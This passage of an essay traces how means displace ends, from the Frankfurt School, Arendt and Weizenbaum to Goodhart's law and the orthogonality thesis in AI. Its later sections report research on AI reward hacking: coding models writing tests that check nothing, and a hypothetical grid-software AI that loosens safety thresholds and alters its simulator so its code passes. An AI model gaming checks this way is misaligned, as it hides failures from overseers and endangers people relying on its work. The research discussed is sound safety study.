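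The image is memorable, but the arrangement served Odysseus well, because he wanted to get home to Ithaca and sailors who followed the song died. A reading of Homer cannot show that a similar arrangement served Western societies less well.

The book's chapter on the "culture industry" comes closer to a claim one could investigate. Horkheimer and Adorno claimed that film and radio companies sorted their audiences by income on coloured research charts and gave each group a slightly different version of the same product. They were accusing the companies of banality in the strict sense, of meeting their goal of filling seats while producing little of value. Whether the accusation is fair depends on how good the films were. Adorno also dismissed jazz, which is a reason to be wary of his judgement of what was worthless.

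Herbert Marcuse, another member of the group, gave an institutional example in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He used "technological rationality" for a way of thinking that admits a problem only in a form the existing system can handle. His example came from interviews about workers' complaints at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago. One worker, called B, said the piece rates on his job were too low. The interviewers learned that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills. They restated his complaint to say that his earnings did not cover his present obligations because of her illness.

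Management could deal with the new version of the complaint by helping B, but the original complaint, which was about everyone on that job, had disappeared. Marcuse saw that a procedure for hearing complaints can also get rid of them, even if nobody lies.

But he drew his conclusion from the wording. The interviewers may have been right about what was troubling B, and helping him with the bills would have been kind. One would have to compare the factory's rates with those paid elsewhere to know whether the interviewers had explained away a just complaint.

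### What is the use of use?

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt made a more general argument about a society that judges everything by its usefulness, as a craftsman judges his tools. A chair is the carpenter's end while he is making it. Once finished, it becomes a means, useful for sitting on or selling, and those purposes serve others in turn. If usefulness is the only standard, every end soon becomes a means to something else. Arendt argued that such a society cannot answer the eighteenth-century writer Gotthold Lessing, who asked what the use of use is.

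Hannah Arendt concluded that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness", in a passage that Sylvan uses as an epigraph. She distinguished doing something "in order to" achieve a result from doing it "for the sake of" something. A carpenter planes wood in order to make a chair. He may also work for the sake of good craftsmanship, but good craftsmanship is not a further product that the chair helps him get.

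Arendt's argument resembles Korsgaard's demand for a reason behind final ends. Hubin's answer to Korsgaard, that the chain of reasons may stop at something a person simply wants, seems to meet this demand for individuals but works less well for institutions. A town councillor may love the local library, but in a budget meeting he will probably have to talk about literacy rates and visitor numbers, and if these are poor the library may close. Arendt's argument is best read as a warning about what happens when usefulness is the only reason people can give in public. Few societies have gone that far. Councils still pay for war memorials, for example, and rarely have to justify them with visitor numbers.

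### Eichmann as a test case

In 1961 Arendt covered for *The New Yorker* the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Her book *Eichmann in Jerusalem: A Report on the Banality of Evil* (1963) describes a man who talked in clichés, had no motive she could find apart from his career, and was unable to think from anybody else's standpoint. She called this thoughtlessness and distinguished it from stupidity. She used "banality" to describe Eichmann and his motives and did not suggest that the murders were banal.

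Many readers took Eichmann to be the ultimate bureaucrat, so absorbed in train timetables that he gave no thought to where the trains were going. If this were true, he would be the worst example of a procedure displacing its purpose.

Historians have since found that Eichmann acted with a good deal of purpose. David Cesarani, in *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), argued that Eichmann was a committed Nazi who made himself an expert on Jewish affairs and learned by stages to organise genocide. He also pointed out that Arendt had attended only part of the trial. Bettina Stangneth went further in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), drawing on the papers Eichmann left in Argentina and his long recorded conversations there in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS man. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million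 Jews, and described himself as both a cautious bureaucrat and a fanatical warrior. Arendt had seen very little of this material. Stangneth concluded that Eichmann was largely performing when he appeared at the trial as a dull official.

In Jerusalem, Eichmann's life depended on looking like a cog. He may have been performing in Argentina too, for an audience of old Nazis, but his record in Hungary fits what he said in Argentina better. In 1944 he and his Hungarian collaborators deported more than 430,000 Jews in under two months. When the Hungarian regent stopped the deportations in July, Eichmann sent another train anyway. An official who cared only about procedure would have been more likely to wait for permission.

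Arendt knew about Eichmann's zeal in Hungary and attributed it to a conscience that treated Hitler's will as law. Her defenders can add that thoughtlessness, as she defined it, is compatible with fanaticism, because a man can hold an ideology in clichés and never imagine its victims. That is a fair reading of her, and it may well be true of many people. But on this reading Eichmann can't serve as an example of means displacing ends. He knew what his end was and was good at finding means to it, which places him with the "powerful lunatics" Russell feared.

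The mechanism fits some of the people around Eichmann better than it fits him. The historian Raul Hilberg found that the German railways billed the SS for deportees at the ordinary third-class fare, with children under ten at half price and a discount for large groups. We cannot tell from the bills what the clerks who calculated them believed. Some may have hated Jews as much as Eichmann did, but their work did not require it. The routine let committed murderers use the labour of people who were merely doing their jobs, and this part of Arendt's account is still consistent with the historians' evidence.

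### Habermas and the other uses of reason

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, objected that if reason has become nothing but a tool of control, it is unclear what Horkheimer and Adorno were using to criticise it. As an alternative, he argued in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) that people also use reason to reach agreement. Anyone who makes a serious claim can be asked whether it is true, whether it is right by shared norms, and whether they mean it, and they then owe an answer. Threats and bribes can produce compliance but not this kind of agreement, so arguing is more than another technique for getting one's way.

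The hospital board, for example, cannot calculate how much a grave case should count, but its members can argue about it with doctors and patients, and some may change their minds for good reasons.

Money and administrative power can coordinate millions of people who never have to agree, and Habermas thought this was acceptable in a steel market or a tax office. He thought the damage comes when they take over areas that depend on mutual understanding, such as bringing up children, schooling and political debate. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld, the background of shared assumptions that makes everyday conversation possible. His complaint is narrower than Horkheimer's and more believable, because someone who holds it can accept steel markets and still object to running a school like one.

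The weak point of Habermas's approach is that agreement does not make an end good. A board can agree on a foolish target, particularly if the chairman controls everyone's promotion. Habermas meant agreement under fair conditions, with nobody excluded or intimidated, but real meetings seldom come close to this. Still, even a poor discussion of what an exam is for gives people a chance to notice that they have forgotten its purpose.

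### Are these theories testable?

Marcuse's theory shows the difficulty most clearly, because it is hard to think of a worker who would count as evidence against it. In his theory, discontented workers are evidence of domination, and so are contented ones, because he held that industrial society implants the needs it then satisfies.

The mechanism is easier to test one step at a time. A researcher could check whether schools cut the subjects that an important exam omits, and whether they promote the staff with the best figures or those whom colleagues and pupils rate most highly. The Frankfurt theorists rarely tested their broadest claims this way, so those claims are unproven but could still be true.

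Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse also said little about the benefits of instrumental reason. While they were writing about the eclipse of reason, specialists with narrow goals were reducing infant mortality and breeding the crops that would raise the food supply. Weber was more balanced, and thought that bureaucracies were faster and more precise than the arrangements they replaced, and that they treated people "without regard for persons". The phrase sounds cold, but this impartiality can protect a pension applicant from an official who dislikes the applicant's religion. Rules that ignore individual circumstances sometimes produce absurd results, but so do officials with discretion, and the critics seldom compared the two.

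### Weizenbaum and the therapist program

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had left Nazi Germany as a boy, brought the argument into computing. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. According to a column in Salmagundi, he was dismayed to find colleagues who understood computers well shutting themselves in rooms for sessions with it.

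Some psychiatrists then proposed that a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum asked what a psychiatrist must think he is doing with a patient if he believes a machine that understands nothing could do it too. He answered that such a psychiatrist already saw therapy as processing information according to rules. The psychiatrist had lost sight of therapy's purpose before the computer arrived, which was why the computer looked like a suitable replacement.

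Weizenbaum distinguished what computers can do from what they should do. He argued that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. He also argued that some decisions about human lives should be made only by those who have lived one, however capable the machine. Progress in AI can weaken the first argument but not the second. A defender of the psychiatrists could reply that many of the patients had no human therapist in the first place.

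Weizenbaum also made a claim about institutions that is harder to assess. By the 1950s and 1960s, banks and welfare agencies were facing more paperwork than clerks could manage, and many people said that the computer had arrived just in time. Weizenbaum agreed, but thought that it had saved institutions from changes they might otherwise have had to make, such as handing the administration of welfare to local communities. Without computers, institutions might have made such changes, or they might have kept the same system and paid people late.

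### Morozov's wanderer

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov revived the complaint in *The AI We Deserve*, the lead essay of a forum in Boston Review (2024). He traces the problem to the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957. It used "means-ends analysis" and worked best on problems with a clearly defined goal and fixed rules. Morozov thinks it no coincidence that early AI resembled the clerical work of the armed forces, corporations and government agencies that paid for it. He quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who said in 1987 that AI's techniques "are to the mind what bureaucracy is to human social interaction".

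Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm distinguished two ways of making things. In the first, a designer starts with a goal and looks for materials. In the second, a Stone Age man strolls through a field of stones, thinking about nothing much, until he notices one that would make a spearhead. If he spoils it while shaping it, he finds another use for it. Morozov calls the wider ability "ecological reason" and wants technology to help people exercise it.

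He thinks that present AI does this to some extent. A feature in one AI service made him wonder whether he could connect that service to two others. ChatGPT wrote the code, and in an afternoon he had an app that produced sixty language-practice stories, in six languages, in fifteen minutes. But he thinks that companies that charge for every query turn their users into isolated consumers. He looks back instead to projects in Chile and Argentina in the early 1970s. The Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky, for example, wanted to use computers to model several styles of national development, so that citizens could see the drawbacks of each and choose.

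In *Trust Issues*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) accept much of what Morozov says about corporate control but see no need to abandon instrumental reason. They argue that solving problems is not a bad thing and that Morozov's own app served the explicit goal of learning languages. They want governments and civil society to build open models that are accountable to the public. In another response in Boston Review, the writer Wendy Liu makes a similar point about where ends come from. A sales bot pushes customers to spend more because a company wants the money, and the bot's intelligence plays no part in choosing that aim.

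Winograd found the contrast between efficiency and play too simple because it leaves out care. A bureaucracy excludes care to keep personal judgement out of its decisions. He did not think that a world of playful machines that cared about nobody would be better than a world of efficient ones. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, pointed out that American defence money had also paid for much of the early work behind personal computing and the internet. If so, a technology's first sponsor does not determine its purpose.

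The musician Brian Eno described a different loss in a reply reprinted by the fan site More Dark Than Shark. When he makes art with AI, he gets a result quickly but is soon bored, because much of his joy is in the making. He compares it to getting the postcard instead of the holiday. Making the art was an end in itself, but with the tool it becomes only a means to the product, and a delay to be shortened. Weber and Simmel worried about people valuing procedures too much, but people in an efficient institution can also value them too little.

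Morozov answered that Schneier, Sanders and Winograd had misread him. The wanderer has long-term projects like everyone else, and the stone catches his eye because he has a use for a spear. This is a sensible clarification, but it brings ecological reason much closer to the ordinary kind. The wanderer finds unexpected means to ends he already has and occasionally discovers a new end, rather like Millgram's lawyer.

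The argument has continued in The Ideas Letter, where *A Real Political Economy of Technology* criticises Morozov for wanting people to explore AI through open-ended experiments instead of guiding it by purposes they have agreed on. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov protests that he never accused his opponent, Aaron Benanav, of wanting society to fix its values in advance. Both men evidently expect people to revise their purposes as they learn, but they differ over how much a society should agree on before it starts. A drawback of Morozov's preference for experiment is that without some stated purpose, it is hard to tell which experiments have failed.

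## How a measure displaces what it stands for

Stating a purpose carries its own risk, because people usually state it as something they can count. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills up with bottles nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

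Wiener also considered a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. The number of real wars it would need to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might secure a "nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything the country cared about, including national survival. The father in *The Monkey's Paw* got his £200 in much the same way. Wiener thought such stories were apt because the magic in them grants wishes literally.

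Wiener also blamed the failure to step in early enough. The factory owner could have saved himself by visiting the warehouse in the first month. But checkers programs of the time could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and Wiener expected machines to act faster than their operators could gather the information needed to stop them. Where people cannot step in, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

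### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar wording about measures that become targets, and Marilyn Strathern with making it famous.

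*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can displace what it stands for. In the regressional variant, the measure is partly noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Suppose a player's score is the sum of skill and noise, which follow independent bell curves of equal width. A player who scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points above average in skill, with noise accounting for the other 5. A coach who expects the full 10 points of skill will be disappointed, but the higher scorer is still the better choice.

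In the extremal variant, the measure works in the range people have observed and fails outside it. A wind gauge may be accurate on most days but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so it will be a poor guide to hurricane damage.

In the causal variant, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A planner who puts up many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run longer. Rewarding length will then produce longer answers that are no better.

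The adversarial variant requires someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more generally that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is right, because the link between height and skill does not collapse when a coach relies on it. The difference also matters in practice, since a coach can correct for noise by discounting high scores, but discounting would not fix the cobra bounty.

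The categories also overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies them to AI models that write software. A model told to maximise test coverage may write tests that run every line of code but check nothing, which the paper classes as extremal. A model told to add tests may write ones that pass without the careful work that usually goes with testing, which the paper classes as causal. These behaviours, both forms of what AI researchers call reward hacking, are nearly the same, so the categories are more useful as a checklist than as a way to sort cases.

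### How much is lost

Goodhart's law does not predict how much damage to expect. Suppose somebody divides ten units of effort between a measured good x and an unmeasured good y. The table gives the true value of the result under three assumptions about how the goods combine.

| Effort on x and y | √(xy) | √x + √y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 9 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
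| 10 and 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 |

When a measure counts good x and ignores good y, the damage depends on how much the value of each good depends on the other. If true value is √(xy), each is worthless without the other, much as a diet needs both calories and vitamins, so putting everything into x destroys all the value. If true value is √x + √y, each good is worth something alone, with diminishing returns, and ignoring y loses about 29 percent of the best possible result. If it is x + y, nothing is lost. For example, if a landlord measures the harvest from only one of two equally fertile fields, all his workers will move to that field, but he will get as much grain as before. The claim that human value is fragile, meaning that the loss of one ingredient could ruin the rest, implies that human value is more like √(xy) than x + y.

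Someone who starts with 1 unit on x and 9 on y will at first do better by pursuing the measure. Under the first rule, true value rises from 3 to 5 before it falls to 0, so early success with a target is weak evidence that pursuing it further will help.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but she gives a robot a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot raises its score as far as it can, and nobody changes its instructions.

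Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be bad, as the landlord's fields show, but the second theorem shows that it is when two conditions hold. One is, loosely, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses as the robot produces more of it. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up at or below it if that attribute's minimum is low enough. This is true whichever attributes are included, as long as at least one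 is missing, and however the robot searches.

The loss has no limit because the robot will always give up any amount of an omitted good to get one more unit of a measured good, even the millionth unit, which may be worth almost nothing to the person.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Setting each to 5 gives a true value of 20. A system that scores only revenue and engagement gets its highest score by raising those two to about 7.1 each and letting the others fall to zero, which gives a true value of about 14.1.

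Value is lost even though these attributes do not depend on each other, because each further unit of one attribute uses up more of the users' limited attention than the last. Increasing demands on a limited resource can therefore cause the same kind of loss as dependence between goods. The loss is only about 30 percent because nothing in this calculation falls below zero. Unlimited harm requires something that can keep getting worse, as hatred in an online community perhaps can.

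Several of the model's assumptions fail in ordinary cases. People seldom push a measure to its limit, and laws and customs set minimum levels for many of the things it leaves out. The robot can lower any attribute without affecting the rest, but real goods often come together, so a child who learns to read for a test can also read novels. The model also fixes the limits on what is possible, whereas new crops and irrigation raised the limit on the food supply. The theorem therefore fits a powerful optimiser left alone with a fixed objective much better than it fits an institution such as a health ministry.

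Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find remedies by changing the assumptions. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its present level, a suitably written score will rise only when true value does. But the robot then needs to recognise the omitted attributes, which the person left out because she could not list everything she cares about.

She could instead revise the score at regular intervals. Revision alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because for a trivial gain, a robot might wreck an attribute the score omits before the first review. The only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources, she can make steady progress by rewarding the attributes that currently benefit her most for the resources they use, and updating the score as her priorities shift. In the case of √(xy), she would reward x while it was scarce and stop once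 x and y were equal. The robot must not interfere with her reviews, and it must change the world slowly relative to how often she makes them, since Wiener's factory owner went bankrupt because he reviewed production too late.

The two remedies work better together. If the robot trades only between the attributes she values most and least relative to the resources they require, holds the rest fixed, and accepts regular revisions, it will reach the best outcome available. Each of these requirements is hard to meet in practice.

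### When more pressure helps

Since then, theorists have tried to work out when optimizing harder for an imperfect measure helps and when it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme.

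Majka and El-Mhamdi extended this work to cases in which the gap and the goal are related. They model optimisation as accepting only options that score above a cut-off, then raising the cut-off. Suppose the goal and the gap are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. When the cut-off is very high, the goal averages about 80 percent of the cut-off among the accepted options, so it keeps rising as the cut-off rises. But the correlation between score and goal among those options approaches zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, and it shows that a measure can still be worth pursuing when it no longer distinguishes good options from very good ones.

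They also give an example where huge gaps between the measure and the goal are much more common than huge successes, and tend to come with low values of the goal. In one version, doubling a high cut-off reduces the average value of the goal, among the options that pass, to a quarter of what it was. A website that ranked charities by the results they claimed might behave like this. Because a fraud can claim more than any honest charity could achieve, a donor who looked only at the very top of the list would find only frauds.

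People who use a measure rarely know which case they are in. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far developers optimise it. They think harm is plausibly the default, because only narrow conditions avoid it. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't tell developers where to set the limit. They could set it too late to prevent harm, or so early that they needlessly give up large benefits.

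*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which an incompetent system could not have done.

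They prove that, under their assumptions, a fixed objective is safe for a highly capable system only if it contains at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance that such a system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when good outcomes are rarer among those that a randomly chosen objective would produce. They suggest that the total could run to millions or billions of terabytes.

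Other guesses give a far smaller bound. If p is one in a million, safety requires an average value of 0.5, and a random objective achieves about 0.01 after an allowance for variation, then D is about 2.3 bits. The lower bound is then 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The true requirement could be much higher, but the theorem alone does not show that a safe objective is out of reach. The theorem's basic version also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes in the same group share a value, though one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. Real preferences are much more regular, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them.

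Their most hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information people can convey, some objective, optimised a moderate amount, will do better than leaving things alone. Like the first rows of the table, this supports using imperfect measures gently, but it does not identify how much optimisation is right.

### Rewarding the means

A measure can also go wrong by giving credit for a step towards the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, she would like the assistant to find a healthier ice cream. If the assistant concludes that she enjoys vegetables, it will serve her more of them.

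They show that even a small error of this kind can produce the worst possible result. Suppose a prize worth 100 takes one unpleasant day to prepare for, valued at −1, and one day to collect. After collecting it, a person must wait about 98 days before preparing again. Repeating this cycle gains (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 a day. Now suppose the score counts each day of preparation as 5 instead of −1. The full cycle then scores (100 + 5)/100 = 1.05 a day, but preparing every day and never collecting the prize scores 5 a day. A perfect optimiser will therefore prepare forever and, in true value, lose 1 a day.

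The example depends on a prize that people can enjoy only rarely and a means that they can repeat endlessly without enjoying it. Saving money fits this description well. A miser who goes without comforts all his life for a retirement he never takes resembles both this optimiser and the people Simmel described. Piano practice is a poor example if the pianist enjoys practising.

### Value capture

Wiener's factory owner knew that he was bankrupt, but in *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people who no longer want what the measure was supposed to represent. They begin with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They then enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and this version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances.

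A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

His main case is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, some schools concentrated on legal research, some on corporate law and others on serving poor communities nearby. Students had to think about what they wanted from a legal education to choose a school. Afterwards, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. A school that kept to an unusual mission usually fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most gave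 up their missions.

Nguyen points out that the deans may have kept their old values and merely responded to incentives, whereas many students seem to have adopted the ranking as what they wanted. These are hard to tell apart from the outside, because employers care about rankings too. His clearer example is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments largely ignored the report and competed for higher places. No concrete reward depended on a country's place, though prestige may have been enough of an incentive.

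Nguyen objects to people being captured by a measure because borrowed values fit badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He flourished after he started looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could. He doesn't think it matters much whether people were captured willingly, since many buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation. He also doesn't object to using a number as a tool. A walker is still in charge if she counts her steps for a few months, then asks whether she feels any better and stops counting if she doesn't.

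He takes this idea from Millgram's account of learning what to want. Value capture interrupts that learning, so a good measure can lead directly to a banal life. But the argument has the same weakness as Millgram's. A climber who abandons the difficulty scale because it makes him feel inadequate may have found a better aim, or he may have given himself an excuse to avoid a harder one.

Nguyen argues that better numbers would not solve the problem, because the features that make a number useful to an institution also make it a poor personal value. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. This made hides a fair way to share out land, but a distant official could not administer them because only local people could judge how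 much land made a hide. Such an official can administer acres, which are the same size everywhere but don't measure how much the land will yield.

Administering things from a distance has considerable benefits. *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Labaree, 2026) quotes Becca Rothfeld's review of Nguyen's book *The Score*, in which she grants that standard systems allow "frictionless coordination". Grades let a student move to another city and let an employer compare applicants who have never met. Numbers also help outsiders hold powerful people to account. A health minister can call his hospitals excellent in a speech, but he will find it harder to explain away an infant death rate three times that of the country next door. Hides were more sensitive to local conditions, but they left everyone dependent on the honesty of whoever assessed them.

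Nguyen accepts that large projects need shared targets. He proposes "value federalism", by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would set common, explicit targets for vaccination rates and carbon emissions, because coordination there is worth the loss of detail. They would work out their values in fitness, music and family life for themselves or in small groups. Someone could then report figures to an institution without adopting them as personal goals.

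This is sensible advice for people who can ignore the number. A walker can take off her Fitbit, but a law school that disregards its ranking loses money and students, much as Weber's manufacturer would lose business. Whatever its dean privately values, the school will still do what the ranking rewards. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Nguyen asks in *The Score* whether people can stop playing somebody else's game, and replies that it is "incredibly hard" and that he has no great answer. Several competing rankings with different weights would probably help law schools more than a change in their deans' values.

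## Does greater intelligence bring better ends?

Nguyen noticed that the difficulty scale was making him miserable, and he changed how he climbed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that greater intelligence does not ensure that an agent will notice such mistakes, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous could still pursue a silly goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. A brilliant mind might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to maximize the number of paperclips.

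Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Parfit's man who does not care about future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he can plan as well as anyone, so he counts as intelligent in this sense. Bostrom chose this meaning because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful even if philosophers would not call it fully rational.

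The thesis isn't quite trivially true, even though we define intelligence as skill at finding means, without mentioning ends. That skill might still require certain ends, or produce them. Similarly, nobody with bad lungs will be a good swimmer, even if we define a good swimmer only as someone who covers 100 metres of water quickly.

### If Hume was wrong

Hume's view of motivation would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because however much a machine learned about right and wrong, it would act on that knowledge only if it also had a desire to. But Bostrom did not want to rely on Hume, and he described three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

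An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs moved it to do. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs that would motivate it. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still steered events towards a goal very effectively.

People often have desires that override their beliefs. A smoker can sincerely believe that he should stop and still light another cigarette. It is harder to imagine a machine lacking the relevant moral beliefs when it has read most of what people have written about ethics, although it could read an argument without accepting the conclusion. We know too little about minds with an alien design to say much about them.

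Bostrom clarified in a footnote that he was claiming most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal one liked. A designer who wanted a humane machine could therefore fail even though humane machines are possible.

### Four different claims

People who discuss the thesis often run together four claims about a highly intelligent mind with a trivial goal:

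- Possibility: such a mind could exist.
- Ease: it would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent mind with a better goal.
- Likelihood: the methods developers actually use would tend to produce it.
- Stability: it would keep its goal as it learned more and reflected on itself.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong mainly argued that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible. He conceded that this thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function. Setting such cases aside, he argued that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world system could pursue. They must also believe that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would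 fail to build a machine with that goal, that no training method or evolutionary process could produce one, and that the society could not pursue the goal effectively itself, however much it wanted to.

These are very strong claims. If a powerful enemy credibly threatened to destroy a country unless it counted the grains of sand on Boracay, the country would find a way. This shows only that people can plan well for a silly goal when something they care about depends on it, not that a mind could care about nothing but the silly goal. But Armstrong pointed out that in some AI designs the goal is a separate component, so a programmer could replace it without changing the planning.

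Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, gives the example of aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so a machine that pursued them for their own sake should have none either. The strong form of the thesis holds that such a machine needs no distortion or blind spot in its reasoning, and that the only difficulty lies in achieving the goal itself.

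This concerns how such a machine would think more than how anyone would build it. Bostrom himself thought that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. *Orthogonality Is Expensive* describes a different obstacle. A system that can serve any goal can't use the shortcuts available to one that specialises in recurring patterns, and this full generality requires impractically large resources. If so, real systems will have goals and abilities partly adapted to each other.

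Even if an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, some goals may be more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. Similarly, an adult of almost any height could have almost any shoe size, but taller people tend to have bigger feet. The word "orthogonal" has probably misled people about this, because statisticians use it to mean uncorrelated. Armstrong wrote that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals. This could mean that it rules out few goals or that it makes none of them more likely, but his arguments support only the first reading.

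How likely an AI system is to have humane goals depends on the methods its developers use. Some people argue that it will almost certainly lack them because they are a tiny part of an enormous space of possible goals. That would follow if developers picked goals at random, but they don't, and most of them want a machine that people can live with, though they may still fail to build one. Armstrong drew the suitably modest lesson that designers cannot count on intelligence to supply good goals and must work on the goals directly.

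The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* quotes him as saying that anyone who accepts it cannot regard education and enlightenment as instruments of moral improvement. This is a fair objection to the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in human beings. Mr A and Mr B became better neighbours by learning something. But they already disliked pointless misery, and the facts they learned let them act on that dislike. A machine might have no comparable feeling that education could improve.

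### Would moral truth persuade a machine?

If some things are objectively right, a superintelligent machine might discover what they are and act accordingly. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them.

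The argument that greater intelligence brings better ends can draw on two views that many specialists take seriously. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would accept or lean towards both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

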